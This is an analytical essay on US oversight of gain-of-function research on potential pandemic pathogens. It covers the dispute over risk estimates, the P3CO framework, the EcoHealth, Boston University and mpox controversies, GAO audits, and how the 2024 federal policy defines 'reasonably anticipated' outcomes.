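Fouchier's starting rate is the weakest part of his calculation. Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015) pointed out that he had removed the bacterial infections from the count but kept the years of work on bacteria. When records show no infections, statisticians usually set the upper limit on the rate at three divided by the amount of work observed, so even the correct number of virus-years would have allowed a higher rate than he gave. Lipsitch and Inglesby preferred the NIH records of hours worked because many people with permission to enter a laboratory spend little time there.

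They had another reason for objecting to lower infection rates based on vaccines and drugs. Workers in the laboratories that supplied the accident data often had those protections already, and the recorded infections had happened despite them. Lowering the rate again would therefore count the same protection twice.

Lipsitch and Inglesby thought published studies supported at best a 5- to 8-fold reduction, rather than a 100-fold one, in how much virus a worker passes on after vaccination and treatment. They called the reduction factors for containment and quarantine arbitrary.

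Fouchier multiplied his reductions together as though each precaution worked independently of the others. But antiviral treatment and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If one infection in ten went unnoticed, even perfect quarantine of the other nine could reduce the overall spread by a factor of 10 at most. The source laboratory's precautions would also help little if its staff mistakenly sent live virus to another laboratory. The CDC had just reported another accident of this kind, in which material sent out of high containment may have exposed a technician to Ebola.

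Some of the disagreement came from having to judge the experiment in advance. Fouchier could report that his H5N1 viruses responded to antiviral drugs because his group had made and tested them. A reviewer reading the proposal would not have known that. Lipsitch and Inglesby made the same point about his claim that viruses become milder as they adapt to ferrets. The claim might be true of one experiment, but another group had made a different bird flu virus transmissible in ferrets without making it less lethal.

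In *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”* (April 2015), Fouchier accepted three of another critic's points but still considered the risk negligible. He agreed that his factor of 10 for containment was an assumption that needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some bird flu viruses, and that biosafety measures could not stop somebody from deliberately taking a virus out of the lab.

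These objections discredit the figure of 33 billion years. But Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is also a poor guide to the risk at a particular laboratory, because it leaves out precautions that probably reduce that risk. They had acknowledged this and wanted impartial assessors to determine how large the reduction was. A funding agency reading the exchange in 2015 could reasonably have concluded that the risk was much higher than Fouchier had estimated, but it would still have had no estimate precise enough to use in approving or rejecting a proposal.

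### The dispute over the benefits

The defenders thought the critics undervalued what the experiments had shown. Casadevall, Howard and Imperiale (2014) wrote in *Reply to “Can Limited Scientific Value of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Experiments Justify the Risks?”* that the ferret studies gave "unequivocal evidence" that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals. Governments could use that knowledge to prepare by improving treatments, vaccines and surveillance. Fouchier added that influenza pandemics had arisen naturally about every 30 years over the past century, so the next one was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory.

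Some evidence also suggested that health agencies used the results. CDC scientists wrote that they had sent teams to Cambodia after finding mutations there that the ferret experiments had identified, and that the same kind of evidence had alerted them to the threat from H7N9 bird flu.

Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that agencies consulted the results but saw no evidence that this improved the agencies' decisions. Nobody had identified a pandemic flu strain before its pandemic began, so there was no way to check whether viruses flagged as dangerous were more dangerous than others. The effect of a mutation also depends on the rest of the virus. One mutation that scientists had long associated with greater virulence and transmissibility turned up in some samples of the 2009 pandemic virus, where it increased neither. Lipsitch and Inglesby also argued that responsible governments should have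 been planning for an H5N1 pandemic before the experiments, and that some were.

Their larger argument was that a funder could spend the same money on safer influenza research, new vaccines or surveillance. One of these experiments is therefore worth running only if it adds something those alternatives would not, and if the extra benefit outweighs the extra risk. Research often has unexpected benefits, but that doesn't strengthen the case for the experiment, because the alternatives could have them too.

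Casadevall and colleagues denied that the choice was "a zero-sum game". They argued that the public was worried enough about pandemic flu that governments might find additional money and pay for several approaches. They may be right, but governments could also spend the additional money on the safer approaches. The defenders' better argument is that safer approaches cannot answer every question, since only an experiment with the whole virus could prove that H5N1 was able to become transmissible in mammals.

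Fouchier's argument that the work was safe also made its benefits harder to defend. He said his viruses had adapted to ferrets and probably would not spread as well in people. If so, the mutations he found are a less reliable warning that a virus could spread in people. He replied that scientists could still learn about airborne transmission in general from ferrets, much as they have learned about immunity from mice. That is a reasonable argument for the work as basic research, but a weaker one for using the mutations to watch for pandemics.

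### The Gryphon analysis and the NSABB's advice

The government had asked the NSABB first to advise on how to assess the risks and benefits, and then to recommend how to evaluate proposals. The board published its advice in May 2015. NIH hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to carry out the assessment.

In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016) told the board how the firm had approached the analysis. Over eight months, his team assessed accidents quantitatively, theft and misuse partly quantitatively, and also assessed the benefits. To assess the risks, the team compared work on enhanced viruses with work on the wild viruses they came from.

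This comparison avoided much of the argument between Fouchier and his critics. If the same people in the same laboratory would handle both viruses, the accident rate largely cancels out, and the analyst only has to estimate how much worse an escape of the enhanced virus would be. But the answer is relative, and knowing that an enhanced virus is five times as risky as the original is of limited use to a reviewer who doesn't know how risky the original was.

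Gryphon found that most of the enhancements it examined would add little risk. A few would add a great deal, and making a coronavirus more transmissible between people was among the worst. The clearest benefits came from other experiments, such as producing flu strains that grow well enough to make vaccines and adapting coronaviruses to animals so that scientists can test treatments. These results supported the decision to release the MERS projects early. They also suggested that a rule covering all "gain-of-function research" would restrict much useful work for little extra safety.

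The report ran to about a thousand pages. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, Klotz (2015) complained of having less than a month to comment before the board's January 2016 meeting, and he limited himself to the chapter on accidents. At the meeting, according to *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate*, many speakers begged the board to be precise and to give examples of experiments that scientists should or should not perform.

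NSABB's final report, *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research*, followed in May 2016. It proposed a narrower category, "gain-of-function research of concern", for experiments that could be reasonably anticipated to produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people.

The board wanted a panel with varied expertise to review these proposals before an agency funded them, and federal officials and institutions to keep monitoring the work afterwards. It thought some experiments might carry risks that no benefit could justify, but did not name any that the government should ban. It also urged the government to consider ways to oversee such research regardless of who funded it. The policy that followed adopted most of this advice but covered only federally funded research.

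### The P3CO framework

In January 2017, during the last days of the Obama administration, the White House science office, OSTP, issued the P3CO guidance. It set out what a department's review process should contain and allowed departments to resume funding once they had one. HHS issued its own version, the HHS P3CO framework, on 19 December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day. According to the Congressional Research Service, no other department released its own process under the guidance.

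The framework applied to research reasonably anticipated to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Its definition of such a pathogen, which *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* quotes, used the two properties the NSABB had proposed.

The P3CO framework covered any pathogen, while the pause had covered only influenza, SARS and MERS. But its criteria were much narrower, because the resulting pathogen had to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. The pause had covered any increase in a virus's transmissibility or pathogenicity in mammals. An experiment that made a mild flu virus spread better would have fallen under the pause, but not under the framework unless experts also expected the new virus to be highly virulent.

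The framework excluded naturally occurring pathogens. It also excluded pathogens altered during surveillance, such as sampling and sequencing, or during vaccine development and production, including the making of high-growth strains. These last two exclusions depended on the purpose of the work. They protected activities essential to health agencies, but they also meant that the framework could treat two similar viruses differently depending on why someone had made them.

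A proposal went through the following steps:

1. The funding agency, usually NIH, put the proposal through ordinary scientific review.
2. If the agency wanted to fund it, staff decided whether it was reasonably anticipated to involve an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen.
3. If so, the agency sent it to a department-level panel at HHS. The panel included people with expertise in areas such as biosafety, security, public health preparedness, law and ethics.
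4. The panel weighed the risks and benefits. It could recommend funding, funding with changes to the experiments or extra safeguards, or no funding.
5. The agency made the final decision and reported it to HHS and OSTP. If it funded the project, it had to impose any necessary conditions and monitor the work.

The department's role had weakened in one way since 2013. Under the H5N1 framework, the funding agency needed the department's approval, whereas the P3CO panel made a recommendation to the agency, which had already decided the science was worth funding.

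To qualify for funding, a proposal had to meet eight criteria:

1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. Reviewers can reasonably judge the pathogen to be a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No feasible and equally effective method would answer the same question with less risk.
5. The scientist and institution have shown that they can do the work safely and securely, and can respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
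6. The researchers expect to communicate the results responsibly.
7. The type of funding allows the government to manage the risks and oversee the work throughout.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

Criterion 3 filled a gap in the 2013 framework. Criterion 5 required a demonstrated ability to respond to accidents, which was sensible after the laboratory accidents of 2014. Criterion 4 was less strict than it sounds, because it ruled out a risky experiment only if a safer one was "equally effective". The riskier experiment could still pass if the safer one would yield most, but not all, of the same knowledge.

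None of the criteria required a numerical estimate of the kind Lipsitch and Inglesby had wanted. The panel could ask for one or rely on its members' judgment. This was probably realistic after the exchange with Fouchier, but it meant outsiders would have difficulty telling whether the panel had weighed the risks well, especially if they couldn't see its reasoning.

CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that experts involved in the discussions welcomed the framework, although some said it left important questions open, including how journals should responsibly report the results of such research.

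The framework also left "reasonably anticipated" undefined, even though a project's review depended on that phrase. Suppose experts give an experiment a 10% chance of producing a highly transmissible and virulent virus. One official might decide that the framework doesn't apply because the experiment probably won't produce such a virus, while another might think a 10% chance is high enough that a reasonable person should anticipate one. The definition of the pathogen also required officials to judge whether the result would be "likely" to spread and "likely" to be virulent, without specifying how likely.

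The government had used the same phrase in the 2012 policy on dual-use research and in the 2014 pause. During the pause, though, NIH wrote to scientists whose projects might be affected and discussed the experiments with them in detail. Under P3CO, an official who took the narrower reading could let a proposal continue through the ordinary process, and the HHS panel would never see it or have a chance to disagree.

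## What the P3CO framework reviewed and what it missed, 2018 to 2023

In the six years after HHS adopted the P3CO framework in December 2017, its review panel received only three projects. It received a fourth in 2024. All four came from NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the institute most involved in research on dangerous pathogens. HHS has published a short summary of each decision.

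| Referred | Project | Panel's advice | What NIAID did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu | Acceptable with changes | Released the money in 2019 |
| 2018 | Transmissibility of bird flu viruses in mammals | Acceptable with changes | Released the money in 2019 |
| 2019 | Work at a network of influenza research centers | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable as proposed | Funded only the other work |
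| 2024 | Not published | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable as proposed | Funded none of it |

The first two projects the panel reviewed had passed NIH's scientific review in 2013, and NIH had moved their money to other work during the funding pause. The panel recommended changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits, and concluded that no safer method would answer the same questions equally well.

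HHS has given two accounts of the 2019 project. It originally wrote that the panel had found some of the enhanced-pathogen work acceptable with extra safeguards, and that NIAID had then decided to spend the money on other approaches. In a newer summary, it says only that this work was not acceptable as proposed. Both accounts could be true, since work that needs extra safeguards isn't acceptable without them. But the first suggests that NIAID dropped the work by choice, while the second suggests that the panel turned it down. The panel's assessment might show whether it did, but HHS has not published it.

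The small number of referrals is hard to interpret. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *High Risk Research* (2026) that NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents covered by the dual-use policies. Most of this work probably had nothing to do with making a pathogen more dangerous, so three referrals might be about right. Defenders of the existing rules argued that such a small number of projects needed no further oversight.

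The framework may also have discouraged some experiments before they reached the panel. When NIAID's internal committee decided that a proposal needed department-level review, the applicants could instead remove the work in question or submit a new proposal. The Congressional Research Service notes that HHS did not publish how many projects, if any, agencies had referred and then withdrawn. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether the framework deterred risky work or officials seldom applied it.

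HHS also kept the panel's membership secret. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) reported that the department did not disclose the members' qualifications or explain how the panel applied the eight criteria. GAO could not establish whether the panel had the technical expertise it needed. The panel's chair said secrecy protected the members, and HHS officials said staff had received threats over their perceived involvement in gain-of-function research. The officials also worried about exposing scientists' unpublished ideas. These are good reasons to withhold names and proposals, but HHS could have described the members' expertise in general terms.

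GAO examined the files of the two projects that NIAID funded after review and found that the institute had imposed the conditions the panel wanted. The system seems to have worked as designed for those projects. The main disputes of the period concerned experiments that the panel never reviewed.

### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

In May 2014 NIH awarded a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studies how diseases spread from wildlife to people. The project investigated the risk that bat coronaviruses would start infecting humans. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, where scientists made hybrid viruses, known as chimeras, from different bat coronaviruses. They wanted to learn whether viruses already circulating in bats could infect human cells.

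The most detailed account of NIH's oversight is *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General. The auditors examined what NIH and EcoHealth had agreed to and whether each had done what it was supposed to do, but they did not judge the science.

In May 2016 NIAID staff read EcoHealth's latest progress report and warned that the work might fall under the funding pause. EcoHealth replied that its planned viruses, which were related to the MERS virus, were highly unlikely to be able to cause disease. It also offered to stop working with any hybrid that grew faster than certain benchmarks allowed, and to tell NIAID immediately. In July NIAID accepted EcoHealth's explanation, decided that the pause did not apply, and made this stopping rule a condition of the grant.

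NIAID reconsidered the project in July 2018 under the P3CO framework and again decided that it did not need outside review. NIH officials explained to GAO that nobody had shown that the bat viruses infected humans, so the viruses did not count as potential pandemic pathogens. The officials also said they did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more transmissible or virulent in people.

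The first reason is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the grant. EcoHealth was trying to find out whether bat viruses threatened people, and NIH excused the experiments from review partly because nobody had yet shown that the viruses did. NIH's reasoning also concerned the viruses the scientists started with, although the danger would come from the ones they made.

The second reason was a forecast, and NIH was not certain of it. As a safeguard, in 2018 it required EcoHealth to notify NIAID immediately if a virus grew more than "one log", or ten times, better than the natural strains. NIH had little data on how virulent or transmissible the new viruses would be, so it used growth as a warning sign. Growth above that threshold would lead NIAID to review the work again, and perhaps to send it to the HHS panel, though it would not prove that the virus was dangerous to people.

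A result in mice caused the dispute. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that mice infected with one of the hybrids had become sicker than mice infected with the original bat virus. It described this result as unexpected and unintended. NIH also concluded that a virus had exceeded the tenfold limit, which should have triggered the stopping rule. NIH told the inspector general that it did not believe the experiment was associated with the virus that causes COVID-19.

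NIH drew this conclusion from a progress report that arrived nearly two years late. EcoHealth's report on the fifth year of the grant was due by the end of September 2019. EcoHealth started it in NIH's online system that July but submitted it only on 3 August 2021, after NIH asked for it. HHS rules required NIH to follow up within 30 days of a missed deadline. NIH terminated, reinstated and suspended the grant during 2020, but the auditors found no sign that anyone told EcoHealth before July 2021 that the report was late.

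EcoHealth disputes much of this. It says it tried to submit the report on time, the experiment did not show enhanced growth, and it had already described the same experiment in its report on the fourth year. NIH could not determine whether the two reports described the same experiment. The HHS Office of Inspector General found no evidence that the later report had been fully uploaded in 2019, and took no position on whether the experiment had shown enhanced growth.

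The auditors agreed with NIH that putting a result in an annual report is not immediate notification, but also found that NIH had never clearly explained how, or how quickly, EcoHealth should report such a result. If the fourth-year report did contain the result, as EcoHealth said in its defense, NIH had the information and failed to act on it.

People also disagree about whether NIH should have applied the stricter rules from the start. According to the Congressional Research Service, some critics argue that both the 2014 pause and the P3CO framework should have covered EcoHealth's hybrid viruses. Others reply that the experiments did not enhance transmissibility, because the original virus could already infect human cells. This addresses only part of the criticism, since a virus can become more harmful without gaining the ability to infect anything new.

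The mouse result alone doesn't show that NIH's forecast was unreasonable, because unlikely things sometimes happen. But NIH thought enhanced growth was plausible enough to write a rule about it, and still decided that the experiments were not reasonably anticipated to produce an enhanced pathogen. Because "reasonably anticipated" had no agreed meaning, NIH could hold both positions, and neither EcoHealth nor the HHS panel had a clear standard for challenging NIH.

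NIAID handled a second EcoHealth grant in much the same way. On 30 April 2020, staff reviewing an application to study viruses in Southeast Asia noticed a reference to possible enhanced pandemic pathogens. They questioned EcoHealth the next day, received an answer on 5 May, and decided on 7 May that the work did not meet the P3CO criteria. They acknowledged that this could change, and NIAID added another stop-work condition to the grant.

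But the staff never sent this application to NIAID's P3CO committee, whose job was to decide whether the department should review it. NIAID had instructed them to "err on the side of inclusion" when considering whether to involve the committee. The inspector general recommended that NIH check whether staff were following those instructions, and NIH generally agreed.

A grant condition is also harder to enforce when the agency funds the laboratory through another organization. NIH's agreement was with EcoHealth, which was responsible for monitoring the institute in Wuhan. The institute cooperated with EcoHealth for several years but stopped after the COVID-19 outbreak, and EcoHealth could not obtain the scientific records that NIH requested. NIH could still withhold money, but that did not give it the records.

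### Boston University's hybrid coronavirus

In 2022 scientists at Boston University studied why the Omicron variant of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, made people less ill than earlier strains. They made a hybrid that had Omicron's spike, the protein that helps the virus enter cells, but was otherwise based on the original 2020 strain. If the hybrid was as mild as Omicron, the spike was probably responsible for the difference.

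The range of likely results was fairly clear in advance. If the spike explained Omicron's mildness, the hybrid would be mild. Otherwise it might behave more like the original strain, which was lethal in the type of mouse the team used. A reviewer could therefore have foreseen that the hybrid might be more harmful than Omicron, but predicting how it would behave in people would have been much harder.

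The team posted its results in October 2022. The hybrid killed 80% of the infected mice, Omicron killed none, and the original strain killed all of them. The mice were engineered to be highly susceptible to the virus, and the original strain killed only a small fraction of the people it infected, so the 80% figure is not an estimate of how many people would die.

The university said the experiment had made the virus less dangerous, because the hybrid killed fewer mice than the original strain. Critics compared the hybrid with Omicron and said the team had made a mild virus deadlier. They were particularly concerned because Omicron's spike helps the virus evade immunity from vaccines and earlier infections.

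Both comparisons are accurate. The P3CO definition depended on whether an experiment had enhanced "a pathogen", but did not specify which parent a hybrid should be compared with. The critics' comparison seems more relevant to the risk in late 2022, when the original strain had stopped circulating and most people had some immunity to it. The university's comparison is more useful for understanding the biology, since it suggests that changes outside the spike account for much of Omicron's mildness.

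The university's biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission had approved the work, but no federal official had assessed the experiment beforehand. NIAID had given the team grants, but its officials said that neither the applications nor the progress reports had described this experiment, and that they would have wanted to discuss it in advance. The university replied that NIAID's money had paid for research tools, not the experiment, and that it therefore had no duty to tell the institute.

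This dispute revealed a weakness in reviewing a project only when an agency decides to fund it. Scientists often think of new experiments partway through a grant and may pay for them from several sources. NIAID staff also checked progress reports for possible P3CO work, but an annual report may describe an experiment that is already finished. The framework did not give NIAID authority to review an experiment that the university had paid for itself.

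The dual-use policies didn't cover the experiment either, because their list of 15 agents included no coronavirus. The select agent regulations apply regardless of who funds the research, but they also didn't cover it, because the CDC had deliberately left SARS-CoV-2 off the list. Officials told GAO that listing the virus would have required laboratories to report each positive patient sample and would have allowed only registered laboratories to work on treatments. The CDC could grant emergency exemptions, but only for 60 days.

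The CDC had made one exception in November 2021, when it listed certain hybrids of SARS-CoV-2 and the virus that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak. It acted after an official at a research institution voluntarily told the agency about a planned experiment. Boston University's hybrid was not on the list because it combined two strains of SARS-CoV-2.

### The proposed mpox experiment

The third dispute concerned an experiment that NIH says never took place. In September 2022 the journal *Science* reported that Bernard Moss, a virologist at NIAID, was planning to study why one strain of mpox is deadlier than another. His team intended to insert genes from the deadlier strain into the milder one and see whether it made mice sicker.

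Of the two strains, the more severe is found in the Congo Basin and has a fatality rate of 10%, according to GAO. The milder one comes from West Africa, is rarely fatal, and caused the international outbreak of 2022. Only the Congo Basin strain was a select agent. Critics worried that the experiment could produce a virus as deadly as the Congo Basin strain that spread as readily as the outbreak strain.

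The scientists were looking for the genes responsible for virulence, so the experiment could clearly produce a more virulent virus. But the P3CO framework applied only if experts also anticipated that the virus would be highly transmissible in people. Mpox usually spreads through close contact, and moving genes between two natural strains might not make it spread more easily. Officials could therefore conclude that the work fell outside the framework, even if they expected the milder strain to become more virulent.

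Republican members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee investigated for more than a year, and in June 2024 their staff published a report accusing HHS and NIH of misleading Congress. According to the report, officials had repeatedly denied that anyone had formally proposed or approved the experiment, but NIH records showed that the agency's biosafety committee had approved it in 2015. HHS rejected the accusation, and NIH maintained that Moss's team had never done the experiment.

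The investigators did not show that anyone had made the virus, so we can't use the case to judge whether reviewers predicted the result correctly. But Congress had difficulty finding out what NIH had approved in its own laboratories. If officials can't or won't give a clear account of an experiment's status, that can reveal a problem with oversight even if the experiment never happened.

The government's special policies also did not cover the proposal in 2015. The funding pause applied only to influenza, SARS and MERS, and mpox was not among the 15 agents in the dual-use policies. From 2017 onward, the P3CO framework could in principle cover any pathogen, including those in NIH's own laboratories. But GAO found that NIH did not require its dual-use committee to assess in-house projects for enhanced pandemic pathogens until it changed its internal policy in September 2022.

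The House investigators, reasonably concerned about independence, recommended taking final approval of such experiments away from NIAID. NIAID reviews somebody else's work when a university proposes an experiment, but here an NIH committee was reviewing an NIH scientist, and the HHS panel would see the proposal only if NIH referred it. Moving the decision elsewhere would reduce that conflict of interest, although the new reviewers would still need enough expertise to judge the experiment.

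### GAO's diagnosis

These cases went wrong at different points. Only EcoHealth's experiment produced a result that NIH described as unexpected, and it is unclear whether better reviewers would have predicted it. All three cases raised questions about referral, because the HHS panel never reviewed the experiments. Reporting also failed in EcoHealth's case, since NIH took years to recognize a result that it had wanted to know about immediately.

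More scientific expertise might improve a panel's forecast, but only if the panel receives the proposal. A better definition of which research needs review would not make a grantee submit its reports on time.

GAO's January 2023 report concentrated on referral. It compared the P3CO framework with five requirements that GAO uses for oversight of rare but serious accidents, including those at nuclear facilities. An overseer should be independent, have enough expertise and the authority to enforce its rules, and be able to review the relevant work and share important information. GAO found shortcomings in the framework's ability to review relevant work and share information. It said it could not assess the panel's expertise because it lacked information about the panel.

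The main problem was that the framework did not define "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people could take the phrase to mean that an experiment would more likely than not produce an enhanced pandemic pathogen, while others could take it to mean that it certainly would. The framework referred readers to examples in the NSABB's 2016 report, but GAO found that those examples merely repeated the definition.

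HHS and CDC officials accepted that the phrase was open to interpretation and said more clarity would help, but NIH officials considered the criteria clear enough. GAO pointed out that NIAID had nevertheless written its own guidance for deciding what to refer. That guidance told staff to be inclusive in their referrals, but the second EcoHealth grant showed that they could still settle a doubtful case among themselves.

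GAO recommended that HHS work with its funding agencies to develop a standard for "reasonably anticipated", and that it publish more about the panel and its methods. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. In its later report, GAO found that HHS had not carried out either recommendation by December 2025, although the White House had published a definition of the term in the 2024 policy.

The 2023 report also returned to GAO's 2009 recommendation that a single federal body periodically evaluate the country's high-containment laboratories. White House officials could not tell GAO how much research on enhanced pandemic pathogens was privately funded. They had understood when they wrote the P3CO guidance that the federal government funded most of it. A standard for referral would not reach experiments the government doesn't know about.

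### The NSABB's recommendations and Section 2315

The NSABB was reviewing the same policies. In January 2020, HHS had asked it to evaluate them and to consider how much the government should reveal about P3CO reviews. In February 2022, the government revised the assignment and, according to the NSABB (2023), asked the board to assess how effective both the P3CO and dual-use policies were. The board discussed draft recommendations that September and approved its final ones in early 2023.

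The board wanted the department to review experiments on any pathogen if researchers could reasonably anticipate that the result would have pandemic potential. Officials could then no longer exclude an experiment just because the original virus did not yet threaten people, as NIH had done with EcoHealth's bat viruses. The board also thought the threshold was too high. The P3CO framework required a pathogen to be "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent, but the board proposed including those that were only moderately so. A moderately virulent virus can still kill a great many people if it infects most of the world.

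The board also recommended removing the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine development. Officials would have to consider what an experiment might produce, even if its purpose was to protect public health. For dual-use research, the board proposed extending oversight beyond the list of 15 agents. It also urged the government to share more about its reviews and to find ways to oversee privately funded research.

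Many virologists worried that these changes would send too much ordinary research to federal reviewers and delay work on outbreaks. The concern was reasonable, because a broad definition can catch many harmless experiments, as the 2014 pause had shown with the MERS studies. But the P3CO panel had received only three projects in five years, so the government could have sent it many more without making such reviews common.

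The NSABB's proposals would probably have brought EcoHealth's experiments closer to a federal review. They would also have strengthened the case for reviewing Boston University's hybrid and the mpox experiment, if officials considered those viruses at least moderately transmissible and virulent. But the board kept the phrase "reasonably anticipated", so reviewers would still have needed to know how likely an outcome had to be to meet that standard.

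These changes would not have fixed the late EcoHealth report. The inspector general gave more practical advice on that problem, telling NIH to make sure EcoHealth reported accurately and on time, and to strengthen monitoring, documentation and reporting for grants that pass money to foreign organizations. The inspector general also told EcoHealth to meet its deadlines, give immediate notice when a grant requires it, and make sure it can get its partners' records. NIH accepted or generally accepted the recommendations addressed to it.

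Congress had already required a new policy. Section 2315 of the 2023 appropriations act, which became law in December 2022, assigned it to the White House science office, OSTP. According to PolicyRisk's *Federally-funded Research with Enhanced Pathogens of Pandemic Potential*, OSTP had to work with other agencies to produce a single federal policy by 29 December 2023. The policy had to identify which projects needed additional oversight because they could reasonably be expected to create, transfer or use enhanced pandemic pathogens. OSTP then had to review and update it at least every four years.

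OSTP's 2017 guidance had left each department to set up its own review process, and only HHS did. The law addressed this problem, which the HHS panel could not solve itself, since a single policy could apply the same test to every federal agency that funded such research. But Section 2315 still covered only federally funded work.

OSTP published the new policy on 6 May 2024, more than four months after the deadline. The policy defines "reasonably anticipated".

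## The 2024 policy and its test for unknown outcomes

The 2024 US Government policy sorts risky experiments into two categories. Category 1 mainly concerns knowledge that someone could misuse, and Category 2 concerns dangerous organisms that an experiment might create. Both depend on the phrase "reasonably anticipated", which earlier policies had left undefined. On the same day, OSTP released the US government's longer *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024), which explains how to apply the policy.

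### Category 1: knowledge that someone could misuse

Research belongs in Category 1 if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. It involves a listed agent or toxin.
2. It has at least one of nine outcomes, or researchers can reasonably anticipate that it will.
3. The institution or the funding agency judges that it is DURC.

The list is much longer than the 15 agents in the 2012 policy. It covers every select agent, including some pathogens that infect only animals or plants. It also covers all human pathogens in NIH's highest risk group, for which there is usually no treatment, and most of those in the second-highest group. HIV and the tuberculosis bacterium are among those left out, because officials thought that existing drugs or other safeguards would limit the harm.

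The nine outcomes largely overlap with the seven in the 2012 policy. Both lists include making a pathogen more virulent, easier to transmit or harder to treat. The new list adds creating a new toxin and drops the 2012 exception for work that disrupts immunity for a clinical or agricultural reason. Recreating an extinct pathogen with pandemic potential has moved to Category 2.

The third condition exists because an experiment can involve a listed agent and have a listed outcome without giving anyone a useful way to do harm. In a hypothetical example from the US government guidance, a scientist studies how yellow fever virus might evade the existing vaccine, and also how it might resist drugs still in development. The vaccine study falls into Category 1, but a committee may decide that the drug study does not, because no yellow fever drug has been approved.

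Another example closely resembles the mpox experiment once proposed at NIH. The milder strain of mpox is not normally a listed agent, but it counts as one if it contains virulence genes from the deadlier strain. A scientist who expected those genes to make the milder strain more harmful would have to refer the project for review. None of the government's special policies had covered the NIH proposal in 2015.

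### Category 2: the organism an experiment might produce

Category 2 also has three conditions:

1. The research involves a PPP, or researchers can reasonably anticipate that it will produce one.
2. It has, or researchers can reasonably anticipate that it will have, one of four outcomes. Three of these are making the pathogen more transmissible in people, more virulent in people, or better at evading human immunity. The fourth is making, using or transferring an extinct or eradicated PPP, or a PEPP that someone has already identified.
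3. The institution or the funding agency judges that the work is reasonably anticipated to create, use or transfer a PEPP, or an extinct or eradicated PPP, that could seriously threaten public health, health systems or national security.

If an experiment meets the conditions for both categories, it goes into Category 2.

The first condition can apply even if the starting organism has no pandemic potential. H5N1 is not a PPP in its natural form, but an experiment reasonably anticipated to help it spread between people would need review. The US government guidance treats Ebola the same way. Ebola outbreaks typically kill more than 30% of the people infected, but the virus spreads mainly through contact with body fluids, and no outbreak has become a pandemic. A modified Ebola virus that spread more easily could be a PEPP.

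As a rough benchmark, a pathogen can spread widely and uncontrollably if each infected person infects more than one other person on average. That number depends on how many people are immune, so a pathogen's status can change. The original strain of SARS-CoV-2 was a PPP in early 2020. By May 2024 officials no longer considered the virus a PPP, because most people had some immunity and there were vaccines and treatments. An experiment that enhanced it could still produce a PEPP.

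Officials changed the term from "enhanced PPP" to PEPP to make clear that the starting organism did not need pandemic potential. The change would have mattered for EcoHealth's bat coronavirus experiments, which NIH had excused from review partly because nobody had shown that the viruses infected people. NIH could still have relied on its other reason, that it did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more transmissible or virulent in humans.

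The guidance also bears on the argument over Boston University's hybrid coronavirus, which was deadlier to mice than one of its parents but less deadly than the other. The guidance's examples of Category 2 work include making a hybrid of two PPPs that could be more transmissible or virulent than "at least one" of them. According to another passage, research expected to make Omicron more virulent may result in a PEPP. Both passages support the critics, who had compared the hybrid with Omicron. But the guidance also notes that a virus may be more virulent in mice engineered to carry a human receptor without being more virulent in people, so reviewers could still have disagreed about whether the experiment needed federal review.

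The P3CO framework had excluded vaccine development and surveillance altogether. Under the 2024 policy, such work is "typically" outside Category 2, but scientists must still consider what it could produce. In one example, a scientist wants to weaken a seasonal flu virus for a vaccine. Because the planned change might also help the virus evade the immune system and cause more severe disease, and seasonal flu already spreads easily, the project needs a Category 2 assessment.

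### What "reasonably anticipated" means

Under the 2024 US government policy, an outcome is reasonably anticipated if people with relevant scientific expertise would generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen, but the definition excludes outcomes they consider technically possible and highly unlikely.

The test refers to what relevant experts would generally think, because scientists can disagree about an experiment and the view of several is likely to be more reliable than the view of one. In principle, this prevents a scientist from relying on an eccentric opinion that an experiment is harmless. However, the principal investigator (PI) does not have to consult anyone and can use their own experience to estimate the range of other experts' opinions, so the person who wants to run the experiment also judges what the experts would think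 of it.

Scientists can't know an experiment's result in advance, but they usually run it to test a hypothesis, and the guidance treats that hypothesis as an expectation. If a scientist proposes to test whether certain changes make the MERS virus more transmissible, greater transmissibility is an outcome they reasonably anticipate. They can't cite that possibility as the reason to fund the work and then dismiss it when asked about safety. The scientist can also use the results of similar experiments to judge which outcomes to anticipate.

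This would probably have covered the H5N1 ferret studies, which tested whether the virus could become transmissible between mammals.

Under the 2024 policy, a reasonably anticipated outcome doesn't have to be the most likely one, and its probability can be below 50%. This rules out a reading that had worried GAO, in which an experiment needed review only if it was more likely than not to produce an enhanced pathogen.

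The guidance gives the example of an experiment on pandemic influenza. Experts think it will most likely cause the virus to lose some function but could also make it more transmissible. Under the guidance, the experiment needs Category 2 review even though a PEPP is not the most likely result, because the chance of producing one is more than trivial and an accidental release would have serious consequences for the public.

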